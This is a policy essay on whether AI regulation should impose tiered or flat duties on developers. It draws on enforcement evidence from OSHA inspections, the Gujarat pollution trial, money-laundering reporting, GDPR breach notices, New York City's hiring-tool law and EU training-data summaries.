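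This is good evidence that compute is the wrong measure for many harms, but it doesn't follow that duties should be flat. Frazier and Reddie themselves want rules to depend on the context of use. They suggest that industry could rate models for particular uses, much as the video game industry rates games for different ages, and that CAISI (as CAISSI was then called) could do so if industry doesn't. Much of the disclosure behind these ratings would be voluntary. Frazier and Reddie would also keep compute thresholds to trigger closer scrutiny of a model's data and intended uses.

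A flat duty on developers is also poorly suited to harms that depend on how a model is used. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a clinic is using it to decide which patients to see first, so the developer's filing won't mention that use. And if every filing looks the same, a tool used in parole decisions gets no more attention than a booking bot.

Supporters of tiers would leave these harms to separate laws on discrimination, fraud and medical safety. Some advocacy groups appear comfortable with that division. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 53, a tiered frontier law, and TechEquity Action supported it, according to the California Assembly (2025). Both groups can still seek broader rules elsewhere. But the division works only if legislators pass the separate laws.

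### Disputes about who is covered

Under a flat rule, nobody has to calculate a model's training compute to find out whether the law applies. Developers have no threshold to stay just below, and no reason to dispute in court whether they crossed it. Frazier and Reddie worry that compute thresholds could encourage firms to build more efficient but less transparent models, or to move training to countries with weaker rules.

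Thresholds also need frequent revision, as California has found. Just over a year after SB 53 became law, Singer and colleagues still list which companies the policy should cover among the main choices facing the state. On 7 December 2026, two new bills proposed different thresholds. AB 1 would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *RTFB* (2026). *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the other bill, SB 27, would create a category of "very large" developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and trained a model above 10^25 FLOP.

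Flat rules have a boundary too, because the law must define AI and who develops it. It may be unclear whether a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants is an AI system, or whether a shop becomes a developer when it adapts an open model to answer questions about its stock. Only a few companies are near a frontier threshold, but thousands may be close to the boundary of a broad definition of AI, so a flat rule could cause more disputes than a tiered one.

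These disputes should matter less if the duty is light. A company might spend millions on lawyers to keep government evaluators out of its offices, but it would have little reason to spend much to avoid a one-page form. The administrative argument is therefore convincing for a light flat duty, but a heavy one would give thousands of firms a good reason to fight over the definition.

### Lobbying

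A company that dislikes a tiered law can ask legislators to move the threshold. California raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which would have exempted a laboratory with $300 million in revenue from the heavier duties without weakening them. Under a flat law, that laboratory would have had to argue for a weaker duty for everyone, which is harder to present as a technical adjustment.

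Supporters of flat rules can also point to the big laboratories' own proposals. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law that would codify the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks are among the signatories of a public statement that Anthropic, another leading laboratory, has "lobbied for self-serving regulation" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

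None of this shows that flat duties would resist lobbying better. The laws in OpenAI's blueprint put their heaviest duties on companies like OpenAI, and a company may support a law because it expects a worse one otherwise. Mowshowitz expects critics to call California's new bills "regulatory capture", meaning regulation the industry has shaped for its own benefit, but replies that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. A flat rule may protect large companies more than a tiered one would, because a $200,000 yearly audit that is trivial for Google could ruin a start-up.

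A flat duty also gives every small firm a reason to oppose the law. Texas legislators gave up within months on HB 1709, which might have required paperwork for a job advertisement on social media. If a flat law does pass, its duties will probably have to be light enough for the smallest firm to meet. Lobbyists may then have little left to remove, but the law will require very little of a frontier laboratory.

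### California's recommendations of November 2026

The most prominent recent call for universal standards came from California, which on 18 November 2026 published recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered in September. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes "baseline standards for all AI developers". The state would set these standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing while they trained, developed and deployed their models. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

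The phrase "all AI developers" almost certainly means all frontier developers, though read literally it would include the maker of the dentist's booking bot. Before the group of outside experts began work, *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) described proposals to put independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies and to require a shut-off for frontier models. One of the four experts was Hadfield, whose own registry would cover only the frontier.

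Reactions to the recommendations suggest the same reading. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) quotes AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI. AVERI agrees with the state that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to make a company a "large frontier developer", whatever its revenue. That change would be pointless if every developer owed the same duties. Mowshowitz reports that AB 1 and SB 27 implement the recommendations, go further in places, and meaningfully restrict only frontier laboratories.

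The new recommendations would mainly change what the standards require. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans, as the California Assembly's privacy committee noted while the bill was pending. Developers only have to explain what they do. Under the recommendations, the state would set the minimum, which would increase the top tier's duties and leave most developers' duties unchanged.

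It would also require more expert staff to write the standards, judge the test results and decide when a model is dangerous enough to shut down. The announcement's list of proposals includes no staffing or budget figures. Private verification organizations would do much of the testing, but Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI says the recommendations leave the legislature to decide who chooses and pays them. AB 1 includes plans for a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. Cal OES has recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*.

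Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on these proposals starting in January. If the resulting law follows AB 1, California will have a stricter tiered requirement but still no flat one.

### A light duty for everyone

Legislators could combine the two approaches by setting light requirements for every developer and much heavier ones for frontier developers. Traffic law already does this by requiring every driver to have a licence and drivers of the heaviest trucks to have a special one. Every AI developer might have to give its name and contact details, list its models and their main uses, and say roughly how much compute it had used. Only developers above a threshold would have to write safety frameworks and give evaluators access.

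This would take little of the imaginary agency's staff time. Storing 5,000 short forms takes 2,500 hours, and disputes about the top tier take another 4,000. That leaves 5,750 hours for each of the 10 frontier developers, compared with 6,000 under tiers alone. If staff also spend 40 hours on each of the 104 visits in the earlier example, they still have about 5,330 hours for each frontier developer. By the same formula as before, the remaining harm at the frontier rises from about 14% to 16% of its potential. The forms and visits are worthwhile if they prevent more harm elsewhere than they add at the frontier.

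The information argument still applies almost in full under this compromise, because the agency gets a list of developers and some idea of which ones to ask about. The list would be especially useful whenever legislators moved the threshold. If California lowered its compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, an agency with such a list could identify most of the newly covered developers in an afternoon.

Concerns about harm from ordinary systems only partly support flat requirements. To address them, the form would have to ask how people use a system, and deployers would probably have to file it too, since developers often don't know. A frontier office would then have to share the answers with the agencies that deal with discrimination, fraud or medical safety, or the form would do little for job applicants or patients.

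The administrative argument for flat requirements fails if every AI developer files a universal form but only the top tier has heavy duties. The agency would have to decide both who counts as an AI developer and who belongs in the top tier, and companies would have as much reason as before to stay below the threshold. The argument about lobbying is only slightly stronger. A universal form may be hard to repeal once everyone is used to it, but a large laboratory would still focus its lobbying on the heavy duties and the threshold that triggers them.

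Supporters of tiers could accept the compromise on these terms, but they have reason to worry that the light duty would grow. Legislators who want information about AI can easily add a question to a form that every developer already fills in. If staff need ten minutes to read each answer, one extra question would take the imaginary agency 833 hours a year, about a seventh of the time it spends on a frontier laboratory.

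## The case for uniform duties with selective enforcement

A tiered law needs a threshold in the statute, and so does a law that adds heavy frontier duties to a light form for everyone. Supporters of selective enforcement would instead give every developer the same duties, with no threshold, and the agency could concentrate on frontier laboratories by assigning its staff to them.

This freedom makes a large difference to the imaginary agency with 64,000 staff hours. If it had to examine all 5,010 developers equally, each would get less than 13 hours a year. If it only stored the low-risk filings, as in the earlier example, each frontier developer would get 6,150 hours. The developers' legal duties are the same in both cases.

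Legislators can make one duty suit both a booking bot and a frontier model by wording it generally. American workplace safety law, for example, requires every employer to keep the workplace free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. A chemical plant must do far more than a bookshop to comply. An AI law could likewise require every developer to take reasonable steps against serious harm, but experts would then have to decide what is reasonable at each laboratory they examined.

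### Responsive and risk-based regulation

The best-known account of flexible enforcement is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. Their "regulatory pyramid" has persuasion at the base, warnings and fines further up, and the loss of a firm's licence at the top. An agency starts at the base, moves up if the firm resists, and comes back down if the firm cooperates. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) calls this approach "tit for tat".

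Two developers with the same duty can therefore receive very different treatment because of how they behave, which a compute threshold doesn't measure. A laboratory that fixes a problem after one phone call might take up an hour of staff time, while one that hides its test results might take up thousands.

The British government adopted a different principle, that no inspection should take place without a reason. The principle came from *Reducing administrative burdens* (Hampton, 2005), a Treasury-commissioned review of 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities. The review concluded that regulators should assess the risk each business poses and spend their time accordingly.

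Hampton found that many did not. In 2002–03, local trading standards officers, who check things like shops' scales, made about 35,000 inspections of high-risk premises and reached 60% of them. They also made over 72,000 inspections of low-risk premises. If each premises needed only one visit, redirecting about a third of the low-risk visits would have covered all the remaining high-risk premises.

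This is good evidence that agencies can waste inspections, but Hampton only partly supports uniform duties. The review also recommended asking less risky businesses for less information, which amounts to tiered filing. It cited research showing that 62% of small food business owners did not understand which food safety rules applied to them. A general duty to take reasonable steps could leave small AI developers at least as confused. The review proposed that regulators use the time they saved to give advice, but cuts to inspection followed in Britain.

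In *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, Black and Baldwin (2010) point out that no agency can enforce every rule at every firm all the time, so regulators have always had to choose which rules to enforce and where. Risk-based regulation makes that choice explicit. An agency first decides which harms it wants to prevent and how much risk it will tolerate. It then scores each firm on the dangers of its activities and on how well its managers control them, and uses the scores to assign staff.

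An AI agency could give a lower risk score to a laboratory with a very capable model and an excellent safety team than to one with a slightly weaker model and no safety team. The scores may end up looking like tiers. Britain's former financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority, for example, sorted firms into fifteen categories. But an agency can change a firm's score without asking the legislature to amend a law.

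### Uniform inspections in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of spreading inspections more evenly across industrial plants. Gujarat has strict limits on industrial pollution and a prescribed minimum number of inspections, but too few qualified inspectors to meet that minimum. Officials therefore decided for themselves which plants to visit and when to impose costly penalties. They could shut down a heavily polluting plant, cut off its utilities or make it install cleaner equipment.

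The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator from 2009 to 2011, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from a research network that runs randomized trials. From a sample of 960 high-polluting plants in three districts, they randomly assigned 481 to receive more inspections and left the other 479 under the usual system. Each plant in the first group was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. Officials could not choose which plants in the group got the extra visits.

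*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that plants complied only slightly more often when the number of inspections more than doubled. This was probably because the extra inspections went to the wrong plants, as they found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections officials chose themselves.

The experiment both added inspections and took away officials' choice of where to make them. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues modeled a regulator that sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and tries to cut pollution as much as possible, and they estimated the model's key quantities from the experimental results. When free to choose, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might visit the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution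 three times as much as the same number of random ones.

The factor of three comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the weak effect of the extra visits, which the researchers observed directly. Both findings support selective enforcement. A uniform minimum sent inspectors to plants where they could achieve little, even though Duflo and colleagues judged the regulator's own information to be poor. Better monitoring of the plants would have reduced emissions further.

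### Choosing American workplaces to inspect

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners oversee about 8 million workplaces and visit fewer than 1% of them each year. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that aimed inspections at workplaces with high injury rates. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses that programme to measure how much an inspection achieves and how much more OSHA could have achieved by inspecting different workplaces.

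Employers had to keep a log of work-related injuries. Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries, most with at least 40 employees, and ranked them by injury rate. About 3,500 went on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary one. When a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, it entered the number of inspections it could do into OSHA's software, which picked that many workplaces at random.

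This lottery created a natural experiment. Johnson and colleagues studied 16,141 entries from the 2001 to 2010 lists, more than half of them in manufacturing. The lottery had selected 6,977 for inspection and left out 9,164. Because the selection was random, any later difference in injuries between the two groups should reflect the inspections.

Being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries (those that kept someone off work) by about 3.5%. This understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never inspected some of the selected workplaces and later inspected some of the others. After adjusting for this, Johnson and colleagues estimated that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. They valued that reduction at roughly $125,000, about 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

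A more cautious analysis gives a smaller effect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, follows the plan the researchers published in advance. It reports a 4% reduction in injuries, or 0.8 per inspection, without adjusting for workplaces that OSHA inspected later. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and Arnold Ventures called it "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

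The researchers then asked what would have happened if OSHA had made the same number of inspections at different workplaces. They trained machine learning models on half of the lottery sample and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 250 different random splits. One model predicted how many injuries each workplace would have without an inspection. Another predicted how many injuries an inspection would prevent there. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results:

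| How OSHA could have chosen workplaces | Injuries averted, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries in the past | 1.9 times |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
| Most injuries that an inspection would prevent | 2.2 times |

Most of the gain is possible without machine learning. OSHA relied on the injury rate from a single year, two years earlier, which may have been high by chance. Conversable Economist explains that the first alternative uses a four-year average, which better identifies workplaces with a lasting problem. An official could calculate this average on a spreadsheet and explain it to an employer.

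Workplace size probably accounts for some of the improvement too. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, while the model predicted total injuries, which tend to be higher where more people work. This slightly strengthens the case for tiers, since a simple measure of size may capture part of what a sophisticated targeting system would find.

In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), Johnson and colleagues estimate that better targeting of inspections could have prevented up to 16,000 more injuries over the decade. This would not have required a larger inspection budget or any change in employers' legal duties.

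### What carries over to AI

The two studies support selective enforcement most strongly when an agency has many firms to choose from. OSHA's annual survey covered tens of thousands of workplaces, and picking the right few thousand made a great difference. But there are so few frontier developers that an agency already knows their names, and a sensible official would choose nearly the same ones that a statutory threshold would cover.

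Past data are also much less useful at the frontier. Workplaces in the OSHA sample averaged about 4.6 serious injuries a year, and the injury model's predictions explained about 70% of the variation between workplaces. A laboratory whose AI model might one day help someone make a biological weapon has no past attacks from which to calculate a four-year average. Reports of near misses could help, but they would be few and might have little in common.

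Even in workplace safety, injury records miss some hazards. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that using these records to target inspections sends inspectors to many firms that fully comply, and away from some whose hazards "have not yet caused grave harm". A frontier laboratory with poor safeguards could easily be in the second group.

Black and Baldwin likewise argue that rare events in general give regulators too little data to estimate probabilities reliably. They also describe a widespread view that risk-based regulation in Britain "signally failed" to protect the public from the banking collapse of 2007–09. Banking is arguably a closer comparison for frontier AI than factories are, because a few large firms can cause enormous damage after years of apparent safety. Risk scores have also failed in other fields.

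Selective enforcement looks more promising for ordinary AI systems. Thousands of firms build or use hiring tools, and wrongful rejections can recur often enough to leave a pattern in complaints. But OSHA could rank workplaces only because the law made employers record injuries. California's duty to report critical safety incidents covers only frontier developers, so the state has no such record for hiring tools. An agency would need a broad duty to keep or file records before it could choose well which small developers to investigate.

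Selective enforcement doesn't require such records from everyone. OSHA's survey generally left out workplaces with fewer than 40 employees and those in safer industries, so this successful example of selective enforcement already had a threshold. OSHA also checked a random sample of responses against employers' logs and imposed large fines for false responses. An AI agency that only stored its filings would know much less about whether they were true.

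### Developers that nobody examines

If an agency examines only a few firms, the uniform duty has to influence the rest through the threat of an examination. The OSHA data provide little evidence that this threat works. OSHA was 31 percentage points more likely to inspect workplaces just above the cutoff for its primary list than those just below it. Yet among workplaces that OSHA did not inspect, Johnson and colleagues found no difference in later injuries between the two groups.

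This may be partly because OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived. A frontier laboratory would know the agency was watching it and might take more care as a result. A firm with one small chatbot would probably behave more like the workplaces that weren't inspected.

Fines could make up for rare examinations only if they were very large. Suppose a small developer saves $20,000 a year by ignoring its duty, and the agency examines 2% of small developers each year and always detects a violation. A developer that cares only about money will comply only if the fine exceeds $1 million, since 2% of $1 million is $20,000. Few legislators would want to fine a small business that much for poor paperwork.

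Fines are often far too low to deter violations. Hampton describes a man who was paid £60,000 to dump toxic waste and was fined only £30,000, so he would have come out ahead even if he had been certain to be caught. The upper levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid work only if firms believe that the agency can and will use them.

### The reply from supporters of tiers

Supporters of tiers can accept that discretion works when an agency has it, but reply that the law often takes it away. A statute may set deadlines or require staff to review every filing or answer every complaint. If the low-risk developers in the imaginary example each attract two complaints a year, and each answer takes three hours, staff spend 30,000 hours a year on complaints, nearly half of their total time. A tiered law that exempts those developers lets the agency turn the complaints away.

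Hampton reports that the law required England and Wales's Environment Agency to visit every licensed waste site at least four times a year, however harmless. But the agency planned an average of 15 visits per site in 2001–02, so most of the visits were its own choice. Its inspectors went to one pet cemetery eight times a year. After public auditors criticized this, the agency began to assess each site's risk, and its yearly inspections fell from 125,000 to 84,000. The agency's poor use of discretion caused more of the waste than the legal requirements did.

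An agency may also prefer easy cases. Conversable Economist notes that the US tax authority audits many people on low incomes because computers can easily show that they claimed too much, although auditing the very rich might recover more money. An AI agency under pressure to show results could bring fifty cases against small firms that forgot to file a form, and avoid one long dispute with a frontier laboratory over whether its biological risk tests are adequate. It would have less room to do this if the law created a top tier with compulsory examinations.

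Discretion also makes an agency easier to capture. A large developer that wins over a few senior officials can escape close examination without any change in the law, and outsiders may never notice. The Gujarat study counts somewhat against this worry. Random visits there found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves, which suggests that officials were not mainly protecting the worst polluters. But the study covered hundreds of plants, and a frontier laboratory has far more money and political influence than most of them.

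A new administration can quietly reverse an agency's priorities, whereas amending a statute usually takes a public vote. OSHA's injury survey ended in 2011 and its targeting programme in 2014, though employers still had the same general duty to keep workplaces safe.

This protection is only partial, because a tier secures developers' duties but not the agency's budget. Johnson and colleagues mention a Republican proposal to cut OSHA's budget by 15%. If a government made the same cut to an AI agency, frontier laboratories would still have to submit reports, but the agency might have no staff to read them.

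### How fast each line can move

Defenders of discretion reply that AI changes quickly and legislators are slow to move a threshold. OSHA reset its cutoffs every year. A workplace needed more than 14 injuries of the relevant kind per 100 full-time workers to reach the primary list in 2002, more than 12 in 2006, and at least 11 in 2008. From 2009 the cutoffs also varied by industry. California's compute threshold, by contrast, stays at 10^26 operations until legislators change it, even if a developer learns to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute.

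Frequent changes also make a cutoff harder to game. Johnson and colleagues looked for workplaces reporting injury rates just low enough to stay off OSHA's lists and found no sign of them. OSHA checked employers' figures, and employers would have had to guess the cutoff two years ahead, whereas a threshold in a statute is public from the start.

The same uncertainty burdens honest developers. A laboratory about to spend a billion dollars on a model would reasonably want to know whether government evaluators will delay its release. An agency could publish its criteria, but developers might then stay just outside them.

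Conversable Economist suggests keeping some inspections random even when an agency targets the rest. For AI, no developer could then be sure of avoiding an examination, even by staying below a published threshold. Like the OSHA lottery, random examinations would also let the agency compare similar developers it had and hadn't examined, to find out whether examinations made any difference. There are enough small developers for this comparison, but far too few frontier developers.

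## Whether universal disclosure uses up an agency's time

An agency that chooses which developers to examine must still handle everyone else's filings. The case for tiers assumes that this takes many expert hours. Whether it does depends on which of four kinds of work a disclosure law creates.

Universal disclosure can take up an agency's time in four ways. The first is intake, the work of receiving and storing filings. The second is mandatory review, when the law makes staff read every filing. The third is complaints and follow-up, when a filing, or the lack of one, leads the public to complain or staff to ask questions. These three use staff hours directly. The fourth, dilution, makes each hour less productive because staff have to find the useful reports among many useless ones.

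The earlier example of an agency with 64,000 staff hours used invented figures for the first three burdens and left out dilution. Real agencies have collected reports from whole industries for decades, and a few now do so for AI.

### Cheap to require, expensive to check

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* why disclosure seems to take little of an agency's time. The agency only has to decide what firms must report and how, and the firms collect the information. Officials can ask for all "relevant" information without knowing much about how developers build a language model.

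Checking the answers is much harder, because some claims about an AI system can be tested only through an in-depth audit, which an agency may lack the staff or legal power to carry out. Guha and colleagues also warn that a broad registration duty could overwhelm regulators, who would then catch fewer errors and miss filings about the most serious risks. They note that Hugging Face, a website where developers share their work, already held over 120,000 models. Their warning is a prediction, as they had no AI register whose workload they could measure.

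Their best evidence is about how hard it is to decide what to report. About thirty Stanford students spent more than a year listing the US government's uses of AI. When a 2020 executive order told agencies to publish such lists themselves, at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its face-scanning system as AI. If firms have to file reports, they take over the work of listing systems, but the agency still has to settle disputes over what counts as AI.

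### How too many reports can hide the useful ones

The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled dilution using banks, which must tell the government about transfers that look like money laundering. The model follows a single transfer:

1. The transfer is either laundering or legal, and nobody but the customer knows which.
2. The bank pays to monitor it and receives a high or low signal of suspicion, which is right more often than not.
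3. The bank decides whether to report the transfer.
4. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

A bank never pays a fine for reporting a legal transfer, so it has a reason to report when in doubt. It also cannot fit everything it knows about a customer into a short report, so the government cannot tell a strong suspicion from a weak one.

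Let α be the share of transfers that are laundering and δ the probability that the signal is right. After a high signal, the probability of laundering is

β₁ = αδ / [αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)].

After a low signal, it is

β₀ = α(1 − δ) / [α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ].

In a simplified model, the bank reports a transfer when the expected fine for not reporting it exceeds the cost of a report. The expected fine is βqF, where q is the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering and F is the fine.

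Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The bank gets a high signal for 90 of the laundering transfers and 990 of the legal ones, so one high signal in 12 is correct. If a report costs $100 and q is 10%, the bank will report the transfers with a high signal once the fine exceeds $12,000, and every transfer once it exceeds $892,000. The table shows what happens if the government can investigate 108 transfers.

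| Fine | Transfers reported | Laundering among those reported | Cases found in 108 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | None | – | About 1 |
| $100,000 | 1,080 | 1 in 12 | 9 |
| $1 million | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 |

At the highest fine, the reports are no more useful to investigators than having no reports. The government receives nine times as many reports as it does at the middle fine, but finds about a ninth as many cases.

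Takáts proposes smaller fines and a fee for each report, so that banks would have a reason to hold back weak reports. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government would put more effort into investigating more harmful crimes anyway, which raises q, so a smaller F is enough to make the bank report.

American experience up to 2006 fits the model. Fines rose, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks filed more reports, but prosecutions fell while estimates of laundering stayed stable. This is weak evidence of causation, since law enforcement changed in many other ways after the attacks of September 2001.

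Italian evidence points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, particularly when the authority followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Both findings could be right, because an inspection may put much less pressure on a bank than a multimillion-dollar fine.

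The model needs some care when applied to AI because Takáts treats banks as honest informants about other people's crimes, whereas an AI developer usually reports on itself. A developer that has lost control of an AI system may want to hide the fact, and a smaller fine would make hiding it more attractive. The analogy with banks is closer when developers have a duty to report suspicious users, such as someone who keeps asking a chatbot about nerve agents.

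### What American agencies do with millions of reports

Dilution should be easy to see in the United States, where banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025 (FinCEN, *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, also received 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which are due whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day.

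If staff spent ten minutes on each suspicious activity report, they would need 800,000 hours a year, the work of 500 people. Agencies apparently don't try, since sources told BuzzFeed News for a 2020 investigation that nobody reads most of these reports.

Investigators mostly search the reports. Authorized users ran over 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in 2025, nearly all through federal agencies' own systems. Of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened that year, 88.6% had at least one filing linked to the main subject, but only 11.7% started from a filing. The reports therefore added information about someone already under suspicion far more often than they provided the first clue.

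Dilution matters much less for this kind of use. A detective who searches for a name doesn't have to read the reports about everyone else. An AI agency could likewise look up a developer in a register after an incident. Dilution is a bigger problem if the agency hopes to find dangers nobody has noticed by reading the filings.

Currency reports get less use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) puts total filings at roughly 167 million, so even 5.4% is about 9 million reports.

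These filings already have a threshold, but the Treasury set it in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut filings by at least 90% a year. GAO stresses that the change would mean less work for the firms that file, with no loss of usefulness to law enforcement. It doesn't present the change as a way to free up investigators.

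Raising a reporting threshold reduces filings less when filing depends on judgement. Doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut currency reports by 65% in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21%, according to a FinCEN analysis that GAO cites. A bank worried about fines can still report many large transfers as suspicious.

Nobody can say with much confidence whether the whole system is worth its cost. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are. In a FinCEN survey, 91% of users who search the data called it valuable, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

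### Data breaches in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) produced a similar rush to report. Since May 2018, an organization that loses or exposes personal data has had to notify its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office received about 14,000 breach reports in its first year under the GDPR, compared with about 3,300 the year before. Fewer than one in five of the cases it closed required the organization to do anything. Some of the rest were presumably still worth reporting, since an organization may have fixed the problem before reporting it. But the office said in 2018 that about a third of calls to its breach line concerned incidents that did not need to be reported.

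A phone call takes up an official's time whether or not it proves useful, unlike a stored form. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to require notification only for breaches likely to pose a high risk, and to extend the deadline to 96 hours. Regulators would receive fewer reports, but each organization would decide whether its own breach was serious enough to report.

### Hiring tools in New York City

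New York City has tried something close to a flat requirement for AI. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required any employer that uses a covered automated hiring or promotion tool to have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

Intake takes the city almost no time, because employers post the audits on their own websites. The city therefore has no list of them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

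The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if it largely decides the outcome, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Each employer judges this for itself, so two firms could use the same software but only one would owe an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count. The study's term for this is "null compliance".

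Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine for a continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while an audit that reveals bias could lead to a discrimination case that costs the employer more. Nearly all the published audits showed results better than the usual warning level for discrimination, possibly because employers with worse results kept them private.

The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

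Complaints also took up little of the department's time. Very few real complaints arrived, and the department left many of those unresolved or reviewed them inadequately. When auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the complaints never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

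This is poor evidence that flat duties overwhelm an agency. Even at a full day each, 32 reviews would take one person less than two months. The department said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited, so the staff shortage was real. But the shortage held back enforcement of the law, and there is no sign that the law caused it. The department also had help it didn't use, since it neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

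After the audit, the department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will consult the technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to look for violations that nobody had reported. Both would have taken staff time and might have revealed how many employers were ignoring the law.

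### Training-data summaries in the EU

Five days after the AI Office could first enforce the EU's duty to publish training-data summaries, the research group AIAL published a count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

The group found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one. It graded 38 of the summaries, mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. These are one group's preliminary judgements, and a provider might dispute whether a particular model needs its own summary. OpenAI, for instance, had published one for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol.

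Some of the gaps are easier to verify. The official template includes a question about which websites a provider collected data from, but no provider named them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version. A newspaper therefore could not find out whether a model had been trained on its articles.

Reading these summaries would take an agency little time. At ten hours each, including time to chase missing summaries, the 59 models would take 590 hours, a little over a third of one employee's year. The duty covers few enough models for the AI Office to check them all. Getting a reluctant provider to name its sources could take far longer, especially if the provider went to court.

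AIAL did much of this first check without using any of the AI Office's time, and is sharing its findings with the office. Outsiders can help in this way only if companies publish their summaries rather than file them confidentially. But AIAL's researchers found some summaries only by accident, on pages separate from the model's other documents. A central list of links would take the AI Office little time to maintain and would save everyone else a lot of time.

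### Filings in China

China's system is closer to mandatory review. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must submit a security assessment, and officials examine the service before it can complete its filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that 302 generative AI services had completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. A separate register of algorithms has thousands of entries.

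The difference in volume is consistent with review taking much more work than registration, but the counts don't include staff hours. The counts also reflect political priorities. Chinese officials check what a chatbot says about sensitive subjects, so their workload is a poor guide to the time an agency would need to check for biological or cyber risks.

### What unread filings achieve

None of these cases shows how many hours an agency diverted from higher risks to lower ones. The American figures count reports and searches, and the New York audit counts reviews and misdirected calls. Testing the claim directly would require records of how staff divided their time before and after a disclosure duty began, and of what work on frontier or other high risks was left undone.

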